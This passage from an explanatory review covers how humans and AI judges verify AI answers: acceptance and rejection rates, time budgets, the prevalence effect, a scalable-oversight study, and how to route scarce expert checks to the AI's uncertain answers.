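Time changes *a* and *r* but not *p*. Rastogi and colleagues use the same sum, but when they add time to it, one equation is missing a "1 minus" and so counts agreement with a wrong AI as a success. Their appendix has the correct version.

A judge who copies every answer has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, and so has an accuracy of *p*. A judge who accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 67% of wrong ones is more accurate than that only when the AI is right less than 87% of the time. Above 87%, this judge rejects more right answers than wrong ones.

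The next table is an illustration. It uses the rise in *r* from 0.48 to 0.67 that Rastogi and colleagues measured when they made people wait 25 seconds instead of 10, on the assumption that the rise would be the same for any AI.

| AI-only accuracy | Gain in accuracy if *a* stays the same | Fall in *a* that cancels the gain | Extra judging time per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 points | 19 points | 2.6 minutes |
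| 70% | 5.7 points | 8.1 points | 4.4 minutes |
| 90% | 1.9 points | 2.1 points | 13 minutes |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 1 point | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.19 points | 0.19 points | 2.2 hours |

With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the extra 15 seconds would still improve accuracy even if judges became noticeably more suspicious of right answers. With one that is right 95% of the time, the extra time stops improving accuracy on average if judges reject one more right answer in a hundred. An ordinary experiment could not detect so small a change, because distinguishing an acceptance rate of 90% from one of 89% takes about 14,750 independent judgments of right answers at each time budget.

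The choice between quick and slow kinds of help depends on *p* in the same way. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people with an AI explanation were faster than people with Wikipedia passages. They also did better on claims the AI had judged correctly, but worse on claims it had judged incorrectly. If each group's accuracy on these two kinds of claims stayed the same for any AI, people with the explanation would be more accurate on average whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. People with the passages would still catch more of the AI's mistakes.

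### Why average accuracy hides the errors that get through

Suppose judges check 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time. With 10 seconds per answer, they let through 26 of the 50 wrong answers. With 25 seconds, they let through 16 or 17. If they also reject ten more right answers, average accuracy hardly changes, even though more than a third fewer wrong answers get through.

Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If letting a wrong answer through does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the extra time is worthwhile until *a* falls by 10 points instead of one. An employer who hires judges to catch errors therefore has to report *a* and *r* separately.

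Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how misleading average accuracy can be, using AI models as the judges. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, answered about 80.5% of a large set of multiple-choice questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, then judged those answers and was right 84% of the time, only about 3.5 points better than if it had accepted every answer. Choi and colleagues prefer to measure the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. This difference is zero for a judge who accepts everything, however accurate the AI is.

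### Rare errors may be harder to catch

So far we have treated *r* as constant as the AI improves, but it probably falls. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people looked for a target that was sometimes rare and sometimes common. They missed it more often when it was rare and raised more false alarms when it was common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If judges treat an AI's errors the same way, they will accept a larger share of a better AI's answers, both right and wrong.

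Adding more judges may not solve this. In one of the experiments, when only 10% of items contained the target, majority votes missed it more often as the number of judgments grew. This happens when the typical judge misses the target more than half the time. If each judge independently catches 40% of an AI's errors, a majority of three catches 35% and a majority of nine catches 27%.

An employer would do better to send an answer for a second look whenever any of three such judges objects. This rule flags 78% of the errors, but it also flags more right answers, about 14% of them if each judge wrongly objects to 5%.

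### Seven and 20 minutes against an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether judges with plenty of time could do better than an AI that was right on 75% of the questions. They told the judges only that the AI was right most of the time but not always. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, which meant that few judges knew the answers.

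In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, questioned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They could not consult any other source. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. The median time was about seven minutes per question.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. In the basic arrangement, open consultancy, they read an answer and argument by the stronger GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes per question searching the web. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model. Ten more people did the research without AI.

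| Help | Time per question | Judges' accuracy | AI-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the AI | about 7 minutes | 69% | 75% |
| Arguments for both answers, then conversation | about 7 minutes | 73% | 75% |
| AI's answer and argument, then web research | about 20 minutes | 74% | 75% |
| The same, with the AI's research questions | about 20 minutes | 73% | 75% |
| Web research only | about 20 minutes | 73% | no AI |

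No group scored higher on average than it would have by immediately accepting every AI answer. This was true even at 20 minutes a question, when each freelancer spent about 16 hours on research.

Each judge in the first study got exactly one question that the AI itself had answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 judges still answered it correctly, so *r* was 37.5%. By the formula, their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of the AI's right answers, but they needed to accept 87.5% to match the AI's accuracy. The 37.5% was partly luck, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the judge caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

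Reading arguments for both answers made people move less toward the AI's answer, and they were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the gain in overall accuracy was too small to be statistically significant. The formula predicts this pattern, which would be even harder to detect with a more accurate AI.

In the second study, the freelancers rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it and after their research. Twenty minutes of research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for what one already thinks. Someone who confirms one claim in the AI's argument may become surer of the conclusion, even if the mistake is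 in a different claim.

Another possibility is that the AI was wrong on questions where the easiest web pages to find are also misleading. The study could not separate these explanations, because everyone who saw the AI's answer saw it before searching.

Recchia and colleagues give several reasons why the research questions did not help. Domain experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert anywhere useful, and following them took time away from the judge's own ideas. In the first wave of 67 people, the questions even lowered accuracy, from 74% to 72%. People in the second wave were offered a $15 bonus per correct answer and allowed to go beyond 20 minutes. The questions no longer lowered accuracy, but few people used the extra time.

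Scores varied more among the ten people without AI than in the groups with AI, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the AI's answer may have moved the accuracy of both good and bad researchers toward its own 75%.

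An earlier study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), had more hopeful results. People who could question a model did better than the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on general-knowledge questions, judges who exchanged more messages with the model were less often right. They suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, which works only while people know things the model does not. The link between messages and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, though, since people probably send more messages about questions they find hard. On QuALITY questions, the number of messages made no difference.

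### How much time a given error rate justifies

Lijo calculates how long a sensible checker should spend on an AI's work, assuming that the chance of not yet having found an existing error falls exponentially with time. In the calculation, κ is the average time needed to find an error, *R* is the time needed to repair an error once it is found, and *c* is the time lost later if an error is missed. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate, *p*, is above κ/(*c* − *R*). Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ ln[*p*(*c* − *R*)/κ].

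In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The threshold is then 0.85%.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 97% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 83% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% |
| 0.5% | none | none |

The best checking time falls by about 11.5 minutes each time the AI's error rate falls by a factor of ten. The share of errors caught also falls, so a low *r* isn't always a sign of carelessness. As long as checking is worthwhile, 0.85% of answers contain an uncaught error, whether the AI is wrong 30% of the time or 5%. A better AI therefore saves time but does not make the final work more accurate until checking is no longer worthwhile.

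However, the checker has to know the error rate. Someone who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but lets through ten times as many errors, and loses 33 minutes overall once the time later lost to errors is counted. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold in this example, an employer would need 352 checked answers in a row without an error.

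Lijo tested the prediction about trust on AI reviewers that checked nine figures in each business brief. When the reviewers believed errors were a tenth as common as they really were, they checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human judges may react differently, and the AI reviewers switched abruptly between checking and not checking, whereas the theory predicts a gradual change.

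*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model to study how much workers choose to check the AI's work. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, and each additional unit of effort finds fewer errors. A better AI can therefore lead people who are bad at spotting errors to hand over work that they did more accurately themselves. Quality then falls even though each worker chooses sensibly, because the employer loses more from a mistake than the worker does. When time is short, thorough checking may be impossible, so workers check less or hand over more.

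Huang and colleagues apply the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Alone, the clinician took 173 seconds per case and was right on all 14 findings in 45% of cases. With the AI, the clinician took 117 seconds and was right in 39% of cases, while the AI alone was right in 37%. According to the model, about 107 seconds of checking caught roughly 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician with the AI got one more case right than the AI alone, so the 9% could easily be due to chance.

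Both models assume that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer, so *a* stays at 1. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, *a* was about 0.82. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, these wrong rejections matter more than anything the models include, and the models' checking times are probably too long if the aim is average accuracy.

### Giving doubtful answers more time

An AI's accuracy varies from question to question, so judges can spend more time on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of the 800 answers it is confident about and 60% of the 200 it is unsure about. If an extra 15 seconds per answer raises *r* by the same amount as before, spending that time on the unsure answers would take 50 minutes and catch about 15 more errors. Spending it on the confident answers would take three hours and 20 minutes and catch about eight more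 errors.

Rastogi and colleagues turned this idea into a rule. They assume that more time raises accuracy when the AI is unsure, and lowers it or leaves it unchanged when the AI is confident. The best policy is then to give confident answers the minimum time and divide the rest among the unsure ones. If half the answers are in each group, the average time per answer is 17.5 seconds and the minimum is 10, each unsure answer gets 25 seconds.

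An experiment tested the rule on 479 people, who predicted whether 40 students would pass a class. The AI saw only seven of the ten facts about each student, so that people would know things it did not. The AI was right for 60% of the students.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy, all students | Accuracy where the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for every student | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
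| Time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time where the AI was unsure | 25 or 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 or 10 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The policies performed about equally well overall. Shifting time to the answers the AI was unsure about had almost no effect by itself. When people also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low, they caught significantly more of the mistakes it made when unsure. However, the experiment had no group that saw the confidence without the change in time, so the label alone may have caused the improvement. Even the group that saw the confidence fell far short of people who never saw the AI's answers.

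The published figures imply that the AI was unsure and wrong for a quarter of the students. A seven-point gain on those students should have raised overall accuracy by almost two points, but it was only 0.4 points higher than in the group that had the same time for every student. Judges probably lost accuracy on the other students, although differences this small could be chance. Without the label, people who had only 10 seconds for the AI's confident answers agreed with 84% of them, compared with 88% in the group with equal times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that long waits on the unsure answers made the AI seem worse than it was.

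A simpler policy is to have people check only the answers the AI is unsure about and accept the rest. The Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and majority votes of people working alone were right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, the people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the others gave 89.3% accuracy. At the raters' average pace, rating every sentence took about 420 hours, and the 280 sentences account for about 60 of them.

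The gain is real but probably a little overestimated, because the researchers chose the cutoff for "least confident" from those that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict or reasoning. Showing people the AI's verdicts and confidence scores led them to rely on it too much. As raters became more practiced, even the search results stopped helping.

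This policy misses every error the AI is confident about. By the published figures, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were among the sentences that nobody would check. Confidence scores are also often too high. Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested on questions with images were overconfident by 10 to 60 percentage points. They recommend using confidence only to sort answers into groups, then having people check a random sample from each group. With 200 checks divided in proportion to group size, their estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy were typically off by about 2.5 points.

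### When right answers are the rare ones

On very hard problems, most of an AI's attempts may be wrong, and experts are looking for the few that are right. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI to discard bad solutions to mathematics problems before an expert sees them. One part of the system, OSVerify, proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each is real and serious. The system may discard at most 5% of the valid solutions, because correct proofs are rare and valuable.

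If 5% of solutions are valid, an expert with no filter reads 20 for each valid one found. On problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, OSVerify discarded about 70% of the invalid solutions under that limit, which would cut the 20 to about seven. Having the same model vote many times discarded about 38%, which would leave about 13. With OSVerify, the expert could use the time saved to read more solutions or to spend almost three times as long on each one. Nie and colleagues used models too weak to solve many of the problems, to imitate research questions that AI cannot yet answer.

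Other recent work also studies how to allocate scarce human checks. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) handles decisions that arrive one after another. Its methods either accept the AI's output or call an expert, while keeping the overall error rate under control even if the AI changes over time. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) is about companies that do not know in advance which tasks their AI does badly. Each human check corrects an estimate and also shows how hard the task is, so later checks can go where they reduce error most. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and sends the human reviewer to those where the AI is least certain. None of these methods determines how long a judge should spend on an answer chosen for review.
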